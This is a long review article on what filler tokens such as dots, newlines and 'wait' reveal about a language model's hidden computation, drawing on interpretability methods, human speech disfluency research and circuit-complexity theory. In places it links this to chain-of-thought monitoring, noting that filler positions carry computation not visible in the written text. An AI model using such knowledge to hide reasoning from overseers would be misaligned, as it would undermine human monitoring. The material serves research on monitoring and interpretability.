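# What Formatting and Filler Tokens Reveal About a Language Model's Upcoming Computation

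## Tokens, hidden states and three ways to carry information

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Many tokens have almost no content, such as newlines, commas, rows of dots, an interjected "wait" and the fixed markers that open a reply. Researchers have asked whether an observer can learn something from these tokens about what a model will do next, for instance where its reasoning is heading, how unsure it is, or what it has in effect already decided. This matters because much of the supervision of these models consists of reading what they write.

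Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked two openly available models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, for the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon. The correct answer is 80, since tungsten is element 74 and carbon is element 6. The prompt told the model to reply with only a number, and the question was followed by the label "Filler:", a row of dots, and then "Answer:". The dots are filler tokens, which are tokens between a question and its answer that are unrelated to the task. Yet both models got such sums right somewhat more often with filler than without, and a readout of their internal states at the dots showed the two atomic numbers.

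### How a row of dots passes through the model

A tokenizer, a fixed piece of software separate from the model, first splits the prompt into tokens from a set vocabulary. DeepSeek V3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The splits are sometimes unexpected. In the tungsten experiment, a dot and its space form one token, while the numeral 5 in a counting sequence takes two.

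Each token then becomes a list of numbers (7,168 of them in DeepSeek V3) and goes through a stack of 61 layers, each of which revises the list. The list at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. It helps to picture a grid, with a column for every token and a row for every layer. In the standard design, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in full, a layer only ever adds to what is already there. Leaving aside some rescaling, the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

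$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,t}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_{\ell,t})$$

where $h'$ is the state once the attention term has gone in. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms one column at a time and looks at no other. Attention is the only part that moves information between columns. Every position produces a query, a key and a value, all of them short lists of numbers. The model compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at other positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted values to the state at $t$.

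The list inside the attention term stops at $t$ because these models apply a causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later tokens. Information therefore flows only from left to right.

| Token position | What it can draw on | What the model could compute there |
|---|---|---|
| "tungsten" | the instructions and the start of the question | 74 |
| "carbon" | all of that, plus "tungsten" | 6, and perhaps the sum |
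| the fifth dot | the whole question and four dots | 74, 6 or the sum |
| "Answer:" | the question and every dot | the sum, due as the next token |

Positions before "carbon" can't contribute to the addition, because the prompt hasn't yet identified the second number. Without filler, the model has only the last few tokens of the prompt in which to retrieve two facts and add them. Ten dots add ten more positions where the model can compute using the complete question.

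Those columns are full-sized because the architecture does not adjust the amount of computation to a token's meaning. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion of them for each token, whether the token is "tungsten" or a dot. In most layers the model selects 8 of 256 specialist sub-networks for every token, though it may well select different ones for a dot than for a word.

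When filler dots come before the question, the mask prevents them from attending to it, so their hidden states would be the same whether the question concerned tungsten or tin. Later positions can attend to these dots but can't get any information about the question from them. Brauer and colleagues also tested this arrangement and found no gain on their tasks.

Filler after the question is also limited because it adds positions but not layers. A value that forms at layer 30 above one dot can enter a later dot at layer 31 at the earliest. So however many dots there are, a chain of steps that each depend on the previous result must still fit into 61 layers.

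The model can get around this limit by writing something down. At the top of the last column, it converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token, which is called next-token sampling. The chosen token joins the text and enters the grid at the bottom of a new column, so a result that took all 61 layers to reach becomes available to layer 1. The older columns don't need recomputing because later tokens can't alter them. The software stores their keys and values in the key-value cache, and every new position reads from this cache, which is the only way the dots can contribute to the answer.

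The model samples a token only when it is generating text. In the basic form of the tungsten experiment, the researchers typed the dots themselves, so the model's predictions at those positions went unused, while the hidden states stayed in the cache. A token chosen from 128,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, and a dot typed by someone else conveys nothing about the model, but the hidden states at each dot consist of 61 lists of 7,168 numbers.

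Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, compare filler with two other ways of answering. A model can answer immediately, or it can first write a chain of thought (CoT), which is reasoning in words or symbols. A CoT for the tungsten question might state that tungsten is 74, that carbon is 6, and that the total is 80. Each written number carries a result back into the bottom of the grid, which a dot cannot do, and a person can also read it. In CoT monitoring, a person or another model reads the chain to look for mistakes or misconduct. This works only to the extent that the written steps reflect the computation that produces the answer, and how far they do is disputed.

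### Newlines and full stops as tokens

Much of the research on non-content tokens concerns line breaks, but line breaks that look identical on the page can be different tokens to the model. Before looking anything up in its vocabulary, a tokenizer splits the text into coarse chunks by a fixed rule. *TokEval* (2026) explains that no token can cross a chunk boundary. *Peek2* (Zai and Klampanos, 2026) analyses the rule used by Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, two widely studied families of open models. This rule keeps a run of punctuation together with any line breaks that directly follow it. If a paragraph ends in "80." and a blank line comes next, the full stop and both newlines fall in one chunk and may form a single token. If the paragraph ends in "80" without the full stop, the two newlines form a chunk of their own.

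DeepSeek V3 also has merged tokens of this sort. Its developers noticed that they can introduce a bias when a multi-line prompt ends without a final line break, so they randomly split some of the merged tokens during training. The later DeepSeek-V4-Flash adds special tokens but otherwise keeps the same tokenizer, according to a file comparison in *Delta Tokenizer* (2026). Qwen3 and Llama 3 turn a comma and the newline after it into one token, while Google's Gemma 3 uses two (Ma and Rui, *Where's the Plan?*, 2026). When a line of verse ends in a comma, its last word is therefore one position before the newline in Qwen3 and Llama 3, and two positions before it in Gemma 3. Outsiders often cannot check how closed models split text. Claude's splitting rule, for example, is not public.

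This affects what a study counts. *EchoRL* (2026) divides reasoning into steps at tokens 198 and 271, which are a bare single newline and a bare double newline in Qwen 2.5. This search misses a full stop fused with a double newline, because that is a separate token. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) instead searches for every vocabulary item that contains two newlines in a row, including those with other characters. A check of 92,448 reasoning traces, some 577 million tokens, found no double newline split across two tokens, so the broader search misses none for the models in that study. Most studies split reasoning at every double newline, but *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that this method becomes less robust when a model tends to use single newlines.

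When a tokenizer merges a full stop and a newline into one token, the hidden state at the newline is also the state at the full stop, and the model ends the sentence and the paragraph by sampling a single token. Findings about line breaks in Llama and in Gemma may therefore concern slightly different things.

### Visible signal, decodable content, causal use

A newline or a dot can "carry information" in three senses, and arguments about these tokens often go wrong because people confuse those senses.

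A token is a visible signal if an observer learns something from the mere fact that the model wrote it. Double newlines in reasoning traces are an example. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) had three language models judge whether the text moved on to something new at 200 such breaks in each of two collections of traces. It did at 33.5% of the breaks in one collection and 28.0% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% between breaks. A break is therefore evidence of a change of subject, although around two thirds of breaks mark no change. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) cites a count in which about 90% of the occurrences of "Wait" follow a double newline. An observer who has just seen a double newline needs to know how often "Wait" comes next, and that share could be far smaller.

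Decodable content is information that someone with access to the model's internals can extract from the hidden state at a token. A hidden state always reveals its own token, so the interesting content is whatever else it reveals. Ma and Rui had models complete rhyming couplets and examined the hidden state at the newline after the first line. In the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, they could predict the word that would end the second line, about eight tokens later, much more accurately from the newline than from the positions after it. Visible tokens do not always carry such content. When Ma and Rui tried to predict eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, they did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

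Causal use means that later computation depends on the information held at the token. Only an intervention can establish this. Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states at the newline, in every layer, with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B then ended its line on the other rhyme in 67% of completions, compared with 1% for Qwen3-32B and 2% for Llama-3.1-70B. Although the rhyme was readable at the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, both models took it from the last word of the first line.

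So a token can give a visible signal without its hidden states holding decodable content about what comes next, and they can hold such content without it affecting the output. Hidden states can also hold decodable content and affect the output when the token gives no visible signal. For example, the dots after the tungsten question give no visible signal because they are the same in every prompt of that format, but their hidden states hold the intermediate numbers and influence the answer.

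### Probes, the logit lens and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from hidden states. Ma and Rui's probes are very simple, with a single matrix multiplication followed by a conversion to probabilities. They were fitted on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200 others. A successful probe shows that information can be extracted from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it, a distinction central to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). In the experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes scored considerably above chance on a property that was pure noise for the model's task. Similarly, a probe may succeed at a newline only because attention copied the rhyme word there, even if the model doesn't use that copy.

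The logit lens needs no training. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer, converts it to token scores using the step that the model normally applies only after the last layer, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The results can mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) showed that the lens systematically favours some words compared with the model's real output, and on some models the lens hardly works. Brauer and colleagues therefore use only the second half of the layers. They also concede that the lens works much better for content with a name, such as a number or a city, than for a goal or an intent to deceive.

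Activation patching tests whether a model causally uses information, and the newline swap above is an example. The researcher overwrites part of the model's internal state in one run with the corresponding part saved from a run on a different input, then checks whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give practical advice on the method and its variants in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The method's main weakness is that its results depend on the set-up. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) notes that they vary with the pair of prompts the researcher contrasts, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that they also vary with the measure of change and the way of corrupting the input. The latter also gives tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into states outside its normal range, where its behaviour may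 be a poor guide to how it ordinarily works. Even when a patch changes nothing, the model may still use the information, since it may hold the same information at another position and rely on it there.

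## What pauses and fillers reveal in human speech

People also make sounds with almost no content just before they carry on talking, such as "uh" and "um", which linguists call filled pauses. Linguists group these with repeated words, restarts and drawn-out vowels as disfluencies, meaning interruptions in fluent speech. *Why Um Helps Auditory Word Recognition* (Corley and Hartsuiker, 2011) cites an average of about six disfluencies per 100 words. This research is nearly all about the signal that an "um" gives a listener, because nobody can swap part of a speaker's brain state for another and see how the sentence changes.

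### Do "uh" and "um" announce a delay?

Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, argue that "uh" and "um" are English words, interjections like "oh" and "ah". They reject the view, which they attribute to the psycholinguist Willem Levelt, that "uh" is only a symptom of trouble in speaking. By their definition, a speaker uses "uh" to announce the start of what they expect to be a minor delay, and "um" to announce a major one. Listeners infer anything further from the context, such as that the speaker is searching for a word or wants someone else to finish the sentence.

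Their main evidence is the London–Lund corpus, transcripts of 50 face-to-face conversations among British adults, mostly academics, who did not know they were being recorded. It has 170,000 words and 3,904 fillers. Trained coders judged each pause against the speaker's own rhythm, scoring a full beat as one unit and a brief pause as half a unit. Speakers delayed further after 61% of the "um"s and 29% of the "uh"s, and the average pause was 0.68 units after "um" and 0.25 after "uh". Speakers also paused more often after "um" than after "uh" when leaving messages on answering machines and retelling a short film, where nobody else was waiting to speak.

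Clark and Fox Tree took the idea from an experiment by Smith and Clark (1993), who asked 25 students 40 general knowledge questions, such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. Each correct answer was a single word, so the students had no sentence to plan. They took 8.83 seconds to answer when they said "um" first, 2.65 seconds when they said "uh" and 2.23 seconds when they said neither. They could apparently estimate how long an answer would take to come to mind before it did. The questioner could infer very little about the delay from an "uh".

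Daniel O'Connell and Sabine Kowal disputed Clark and Fox Tree's account in 2005. Clark and Fox Tree had relied on coders who judged pauses by ear, so O'Connell and Kowal measured the pauses in recordings of six media interviews with Hillary Clinton. Usually no silence followed either "uh" or "um". When silences did follow, their lengths overlapped so much between the two fillers that a listener could not have used the filler to predict the length of the silence.

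*Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* (2014), a Language Log blog post by the linguist Mark Liberman, uses far more data. Switchboard is a collection of American telephone conversations with timings for every word, and it contains 21,076 "um"s and 68,991 "uh"s. Silence followed 74% of the "um"s and about half of the "uh"s, but the lengths of the silences after the two words were so nearly identical that Liberman checked his code for a bug.

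In *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um* (2014), published on the same blog, Clark and Fox Tree replied that their critics had confused delay with silence. The filler is part of the delay, and "um" takes longer to say than "uh" (a median of 417 milliseconds in Switchboard, compared with 286). They also recomputed the Clinton figures and found an average silence of 340 milliseconds after "uh" and 420 after "um", a difference too large to attribute to chance. They also objected that Liberman had pooled silences within and between clauses. A one-second gap is normal between clauses but disruptive within one, and in their theory speakers announce delays according to how disruptive they will be.

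Clark and Fox Tree's original averages must count a filler with no pause after it as a pause of zero, because the shortest pause in their coding is half a unit and their average for "uh" is a quarter of a unit. Dividing each average by the share of fillers followed by a pause gives very roughly 1.1 units for "um" and 0.9 for "uh", which is much nearer to Liberman's result. So a pause is more likely after "um" than after "uh", but when there is a pause, the choice of filler is a poor guide to its length. Separating the fillers by clause position may not support the claim that "um" signals a longer pause either, since "um" is more common at clause boundaries, where speakers pause longest anyway.

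Most of the roughly 19,200 pauses in the London–Lund conversations had no filler before them. Speakers used one before about 10% of the pauses inside a phrase and 4% of those at a boundary. Inside a phrase, the share rose with the length of the pause, from about 9% for the shortest to 31% for the longest, mostly because of "um". An "um" is therefore decent evidence that a delay is coming, but its absence is hardly any evidence that the speaker will go straight on.

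A change in the pronunciation of "the" is a more reliable warning. Speakers normally say "thuh" but occasionally say "thee", rhyming with "see". Fox Tree and Clark (1997), in *Pronouncing “the” as “thee” to signal problems in speaking*, matched each of the 461 noun phrases with "thee" in the London–Lund conversations to a nearby "thuh" phrase from the same speaker. Speakers immediately suspended their speech after 81% of the "thee"s and 7% of the "thuh"s. A suspension could be a pause, a filler, a repetition or a fresh start, so the 81% isn't directly comparable with the figures for silence after "um". "Thee" also appeared in a good share of the noun phrases in which the speaker broke off right after "the", 371 of 607.

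Because the vowel comes before the break, the speaker must have registered the problem at some level while still talking fluently. Clark and Fox Tree make a similar argument from "thee-yuh", the usual way of running "the" and "uh" together. A speaker who had already begun to say "thuh" could not produce "thee-yuh", so anyone who says it must have planned the "uh" from the start.

### Where fillers occur

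Speakers use more fillers where they have more to plan. In the London–Lund conversations, Clark and Fox Tree counted 43 fillers per 1,000 opportunities at the boundary of an intonation unit (a stretch of speech with a single melody), 27 after its first word and 13 later on. *Can filled pauses be represented as linguistic items?* (Kirjavainen, Crible and Beeching, 2021) reviews studies in which speakers were also more likely to produce a filler before rare or complex words. Choosing among several options may have the same effect. Clark and Fox Tree illustrate this with a speaker in the corpus who, offered vermouth, whisky or wine, replies "uh" and then "oh dear", but they did not count such cases.

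Studies conflict on whether longer utterances contain more hesitations. Older studies found more hesitations in longer and more complex utterances. According to Kirjavainen and colleagues, more recent work found that utterance length does not predict filled pauses ("uh" and "um"), though it does predict other disfluencies. Part of the conflict may come from differences in what the studies counted, since "hesitation" can cover much more than filled pauses.

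Kirjavainen and colleagues studied 3.4 million words of British conversation from 2012 to 2016 and found that the words most often following "um" were common ones: "and", "but", "so" and "I". This is what we would expect if "um" often marks the start of a new stretch of talk, and only sometimes a search for one difficult word. "Uh" is more typical of the middle of an utterance and of self-correction.

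Speakers also differ in how often they use fillers. Among the 65 people who spoke more than 1,000 words each in the London–Lund conversations, the rate ranged from 1.2 to 88.5 fillers per 1,000 words. An observer who doesn't know a speaker's usual rate can't tell whether three "um"s in a minute is high or low for that person.

### What listeners infer

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, tested whether listeners can hear how sure a speaker is. An "uh" or "um" before an answer made the speaker seem less certain than a silence of the same length did. Before "I don't know", the effect reversed, and a filler made listeners think the speaker was more likely to know the answer. It made no significant difference whether the filler was "uh" or "um", which fits poorly with a theory that gives them different meanings.

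Fillers also change what listeners expect to hear next. In eye-tracking experiments by Jennifer Arnold and others, people who heard "click on thee uh" tended to look at something the speaker had not yet mentioned, or at an odd shape with no familiar name. They might simply have learned that new things often follow "uh". Barr and Seyfeddinipur (2009), in *The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency*, tested this with 92 students, who used a mouse to choose between two abstract images. They had already heard a description of only one of the images. The next description opened with "um" or a cough or sniffle, followed by a silence.

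When the speaker was the person who had described the old image, the students moved the mouse further towards the new image after "um", by about 10% of the distance, before the description began. "Um" had no significant effect when the speaker was someone else, for whom both images were new. The students were evidently working out what that particular speaker would find hard.

Other benefits of fillers don't require listeners to infer that the speaker is having trouble. Corley and Hartsuiker had people press a button for one of two pictures when a recorded voice named it. They put a delay either just before the name or earlier in the same sentence, so the total time to the name did not change. Putting the delay just before the name sped up responses by 32 milliseconds when it was an "um", 27 when it was a silence of equal length, and 56 when it was an electronic tone. The differences between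 the three were not reliable. A tone is not a sign that the speaker is having trouble, so the delay alone is enough to explain why people recognise the word sooner.

The two experiments are compatible. Barr and Seyfeddinipur found that "um" affected only what listeners expected before the description started. Once the description was under way, "um" helped no more than a cough, as one would expect if any delay of that length helps recognition equally. But neither result settles whether speakers intend "um" to help. Clark and Fox Tree themselves point out that listeners could use "um" just as well if it were only a symptom.

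### Fillers in lies and truthful speech

Lying is a natural test of whether fillers reveal a speaker's intent. Inventing a story takes effort, which should make liars hesitate more, but they may also monitor their speech and so hesitate less.

In *Lies, Lies and More Lies* (Arciuli, Villar and Mallard, 2009), 32 people gave their true opinion on one social issue and a false opinion on another. "Um" made up about 2.3% of the words in the truthful interviews and 1.6% in the false ones. *Um, I can tell you're lying* (Arciuli, Mallard and Villar, 2010) used the same kind of task and found that the "um"s in lies were shorter as well as rarer.

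The 2009 paper also analyses police recordings of phone calls by a man whom a jury later convicted of murdering his wife. Arciuli and colleagues kept only the statements they could check against the evidence. "Um" made up 3.71% of 1,077 truthful words and 0.12% of 883 deceptive ones, or about 40 uses compared with one. The difference is large, but it comes from a single speaker, and the truthful passages include his halting admission to his mistress that he had lied to her. An awkward confession may well prompt "um" whether or not it is true.

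In *Pauses in Deceptive Speech* (2006), Benus, Enos and colleagues recorded 32 people who tried to persuade an interviewer that they had achieved certain test results, most of them false. After each reply, the speakers pressed a hidden pedal to mark whether it contained anything untrue. Filled pauses were rarer in false replies than in true ones, but they were no rarer overall when speakers were misleading the interviewer about a test than when they had nothing to hide. A classifier that used the sound of each filler and the surrounding speech was wrong in 35.8% of cases, compared with 36.1% for guessing "true" every time.

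Other studies disagree about whether liars use more fillers. Benus and colleagues cite mock police interrogations in which liars used more, and an analysis of 120 independent samples in which the combined effect was negligible. *Prosodic Features of Lying*, a study of Jordanian Arabic, found more and longer filled pauses in lies, the opposite of what Arciuli and colleagues found in English. Because the direction of the effect varies across languages, tasks and definitions of a lie, we can't conclude from a count of fillers that a speaker means to deceive.

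### Symptom, signal or time for planning

Researchers have three compatible explanations for fillers. On the symptom account, a filler is an involuntary by-product of difficulty. Fillers cluster at boundaries and before rare words, which supports this account, but speakers have more control over them than it implies. Clark and Fox Tree cite a study in which Columbia University lecturers used 3.23 fillers a minute in lectures and 5.18 in interviews, although they paused more when lecturing. In another study, people produced 2.06 fillers a minute when speaking in time with a metronome and 8.98 when speaking freely at the same rate.

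On the signal account, speakers choose a filler to tell a listener something. The contrast between "um" and "uh" and the drop in formal speech fit this account well. A 2012 experiment by Ian Finlayson and Martin Corley, quoted on Language Log, is evidence against it, because participants were no more disfluent in dialogue than in monologue. Autism offers another test, since autistic people often find the social side of conversation harder and so might use fewer of the fillers that serve a listener. *Speaker-Versus Listener-Oriented Disfluency* (Engelhardt, Alfridijanta and colleagues, 2017) tabulates the earlier results. One study found fewer filled pauses, another found fewer "um"s but just as many "uh"s, and a third found no difference. These studies had between 13 and 24 autistic participants each, and the comparison groups were not always well matched.

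One explanation for fillers is that they give the speaker time to plan. Silence would give just as much time, so for people this explanation also needs a social reason to make a sound, such as keeping others from interrupting. Preventing interruptions cannot be the only reason, because people also say "um" to answering machines.

Each account leads to a different prediction about the non-content tokens in a language model's output.

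| Account | Prediction for a language model | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom of difficulty | Fillers are more frequent before hard steps and wrong answers, and blocking them leaves accuracy unchanged | Compare easy and hard problems, then block the fillers |
| Signal to a listener | The rate of fillers depends on the expected reader, even when the problem stays the same | Keep the problem fixed and vary the audience in the prompt |
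| Time for planning | Extra tokens improve the answer, even if someone else typed them | Add or remove tokens and measure accuracy |

The researchers typed the dots in the tungsten experiment, so the dots can't be a symptom or a signal, and the small gain in accuracy fits only the time-buying explanation. Hesitation words such as "wait" are harder to classify because the model writes them itself. Even if they turned out to be common before difficult steps, all three explanations would still be possible.

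### Where the comparison breaks

A speaker works under time pressure because words take a variable time to come to mind and a listener may interrupt or lose interest. A model has no such listener, and it can't stall in the middle of a sentence because it uses the same number of layers for an unpredictable token as for an obvious one. Difficulty that would delay a person instead spreads the model's probability over many candidate tokens, which can't be seen in the finished text alone. A model's "um" therefore can't signal a coming silence. The nearest equivalent to a long delay is a long run of further tokens before the answer.

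A person can keep planning during a silent pause, but a model does no further computation for its answer until it has another token to process. The idea that fillers provide time to plan therefore applies more literally to models than to people. Because every token takes about the same amount of computation, the amount used at a filler doesn't indicate how difficult the problem was for the model.

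Corley and Hartsuiker note that broadcasters tend to edit disfluencies out of interviews and that print media tend to omit them. When "um" does appear in writing, the writer usually put it there on purpose. A reader's comment under the Language Log post quotes a text message suggesting that driving lessons in China might be "more, um, intensive" than in America. The writer used "um" to mark a euphemism, not because they were stuck for a word. A model trained mostly on edited text therefore learns where writers use "um" for effect, which need not be related to the model's own difficulty in predicting the next word.

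Transcripts of real conversation would not remove the problem. They record where people hesitated, so a model could learn from them to put "um" before rare words. The symptom account predicts that fillers in the model's output will coincide with difficult words, but imitation could produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need cases that are hard for the model and easy for people, or the reverse.

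## What theory and training experiments say about extra tokens

If extra tokens give a model time to plan, it should be able to solve some problems with them that it can't solve without them. Theorists have worked out which problems these could be, and several groups have trained models to test whether they learn to use the extra tokens. Filler tokens such as dots add positions but no layers, so they can help only with work that splits into independent parts.

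### Side by side or one after another

Pfau and colleagues chose a puzzle that splits up in this way, a version of a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the task is to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, keeping only the last digit of each sum and ignoring carries. For example, the list A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13 contains six pairs, so six dots are enough to give each pair its own.

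| Dot | Pair | Sum | Third string needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 70 | 30 | no |
| 2 | A, C | 27 | 83 | no |
| 3 | A, D | 18 | 92 | no |
| 4 | B, C | 97 | 13 | yes, D |
| 5 | B, D | 88 | 22 | yes, C |
| 6 | C, D | 35 | 75 | yes, B |

In one layer, the model adds a different pair of strings at each dot. In the next, it compares the string needed to complete each pair's triple with the whole list at once, which covers every triple containing that pair. The answer position then attends to all the dots and checks for a match. A list of 12 strings has 66 pairs and 220 triples, so the model needs 66 dots but still only three steps. Without dots, it has to fit the same 66 sums into the positions of the list.

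A shell game is different because each swap's effect on the ball depends on where the earlier swaps left it. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, someone swaps two cups at a time, and the model must work out where the ball ends up. One shortcut is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that 64 swaps take six rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the model's number of layers is fixed. Theorists believe that no fixed number of rounds is enough, even if the model gets any reasonable number of dots. With a chain of thought, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, so it needs only a few layers per swap.

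### TC0

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this distinction precise with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of logic gates that turns input bits into an output bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, roughly the number of steps that must happen in order.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with polynomially many threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether more than a fixed number of its inputs are on. Circuits for longer inputs can have more gates, up to some fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^3$, but no more depth. AC0 is a smaller class, whose circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates.

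Some problems in TC0 look sequential. One is parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and which AC0 circuits cannot compute. A TC0 circuit can test in parallel whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on, instead of going through the bits in turn. For 1011, the answers are yes, yes, yes and no, and the alternating sum $1 - 1 + 1 - 0 = 1$ shows that the count is odd. This takes two layers of gates for a string of any length.

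A transformer with a fixed number of layers that must answer immediately can solve only problems in TC0. Pfau and colleagues explain why filler doesn't change this. If a circuit with $p(n)$ gates can simulate the model on $n$ tokens, where $p$ is a polynomial, then a circuit with $p(n + n^k)$ gates can simulate it after $n^k$ dots are added. The number of gates is still polynomial and the depth is still constant, as TC0 requires.

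A written chain of thought of polynomial length raises the limit to P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that P is larger than TC0. If they are right, a model can solve some problems by writing out its steps but not by producing dots. Likely examples include composing a long list of shuffles, as in the shell game, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

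### What the theorems prove

The argument from circuit size sets an upper limit, but it doesn't show that filler adds anything. Two papers from May 2025 address whether it does: *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal) and *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade). In the table below, precision is the number of bits the model uses to store each number. It can be constant or grow slowly with the input, in proportion to $\log n$.

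| Precision | Fixed-depth model without filler | With polynomially many filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | only part of AC0 | exactly AC0 |
| Grows with $\log n$ | at most TC0, perhaps less | exactly TC0 |

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof of the TC0 result resembles the 3SUM scheme. Any problem in TC0 can be written as a formula about positions in the input, built from phrases such as "there is a position" and "for most pairs of positions". A formula with $k$ variables has $n^k$ possible assignments of positions to variables, and the construction gives each assignment its own filler token. Each layer then evaluates one level of the formula at all these tokens in parallel.

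The proof concerns an idealised transformer in which each attention head gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and none to the rest. Real models spread some weight over every position. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) showed that this difference matters little, and that expressive power depends on precision and depth. With polynomially many filler tokens, the results hold for both kinds of attention and for models of any width, provided each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others.

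A model with filler can compute everything in TC0, but that doesn't prove that a model without filler can't. London and Kanade's proof that filler adds power applies only to models with constant precision, which they regard as an approximation of heavily compressed models. Circuits whose size is bounded by one fixed power of $n$ can imitate such a model when it has no filler, and some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. This proof allows a separately designed model for every input length. If one simple procedure has to generate all the models, the proof covers only models of a given depth and needs more than polynomially many extra tokens.

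At the higher precision, London and Kanade could not prove that filler helps, because the known lower bounds on the size of TC0 circuits were too weak. Stronger bounds may come soon. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) describes a series of lower bounds that AI systems proved in November 2026, including one for matrix multiplication that had seemed far out of reach, though none of those he lists concerns TC0.

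London and Kanade also proved, again at constant precision, that for a model of any depth, some deeper model can solve problems that the shallower one cannot, even with polynomially many extra tokens. Running the same layers repeatedly does add depth, and *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes repetition and filler as complementary because filler expands the workspace while repetition lengthens the sequence of steps.

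None of these theorems directly explains a gain from ten dots, because for a question of 100 tokens, $n^2$ is 10,000 and $n^3$ is a million. London and Kanade acknowledge that a model may need orders of magnitude more pause tokens than input tokens.

### Learning to use the dots

Pfau and colleagues trained a small Llama-type model (34 million parameters, four layers) from scratch on ten million 3SUM problems. Half of the training examples had dots between the problem and the answer, and the other half had the pair sums written out there. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, the model was right 100% of the time after dots. Models trained only to answer immediately reached 66%, which is close to guessing, despite five times as many passes through the training data. On lists of six, models succeeded with or without the dots.

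In a second task, the model had to count the pairs of strings that add up to zero. The strings were scrambled, and the key to unscramble them came at the end, so the model could not start matching pairs as it read. The filler was the input repeated with dots in between. The best of five runs scored 93.6% with filler, 78.7% without it and 95.1% with a chain of thought. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%.

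To check that the model was computing something useful at the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze all of it except the last attention layer, then retrained that layer with fewer dots available. On lists of 14 strings, accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the original 184. This is consistent with an efficient solution, because there were about twice as many dots as pairs of strings. On problems that a model could solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough.

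The 3SUM experiment is good evidence that dots made the problem learnable, but weaker evidence that they extended what the architecture can do. Without filler, training failed to find a solution for lists of 12, but the model may still have had the capacity for one. Pfau and colleagues mention a theoretical estimate that even a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 strings, though they consider it unrealistic.

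The models also needed a particular kind of training data. Models trained only on problems with dots stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without filler. Adding written solutions to the training data helped only when the steps were independent of each other. Pfau and colleagues also tried a more human-like chain of thought, which checks whether the first digits of a triple add up to zero and moves on to the second digits only if they do. In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of these chains and dots were no more accurate with dots than without filler. In the ninth, the model scored over 95%, but it still got 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly relied on them.

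London and Kanade had the same difficulty when they trained a two-layer model on the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. When the final answer was the only feedback, no version of the model did better than chance. They therefore added hints by training the model to predict, at each pause token, the answer to one of the threshold questions, such as whether the string contained at least 17 ones. The model learned parity with these hints and one pause token per bit, but without pause tokens its accuracy fell to chance by the time strings reached 100 bits.

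That comparison isn't quite even, because the model without pause tokens had different hints. Its earlier positions could not see the whole string, so it had to predict the parity of the bits so far. When London and Kanade let every position see the whole string by removing the causal mask, without adding pause tokens, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits. Much of the benefit of pause tokens on this task therefore seems to come from having more positions that can see the entire input. The model with pause tokens still did better, which London and Kanade attribute to having separate places for intermediate results.

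### Pause tokens from the start or added late

Ordinary text has no labels for what a model should compute at a pause. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) tried training with pauses anyway. They added a pause token to the vocabulary and inserted it at random during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pauses took up 10% of the positions, and the model did not have to predict them. During fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts a model to a task, they put 10 or 50 pause tokens after each question and ignored the model's output until the last pause.

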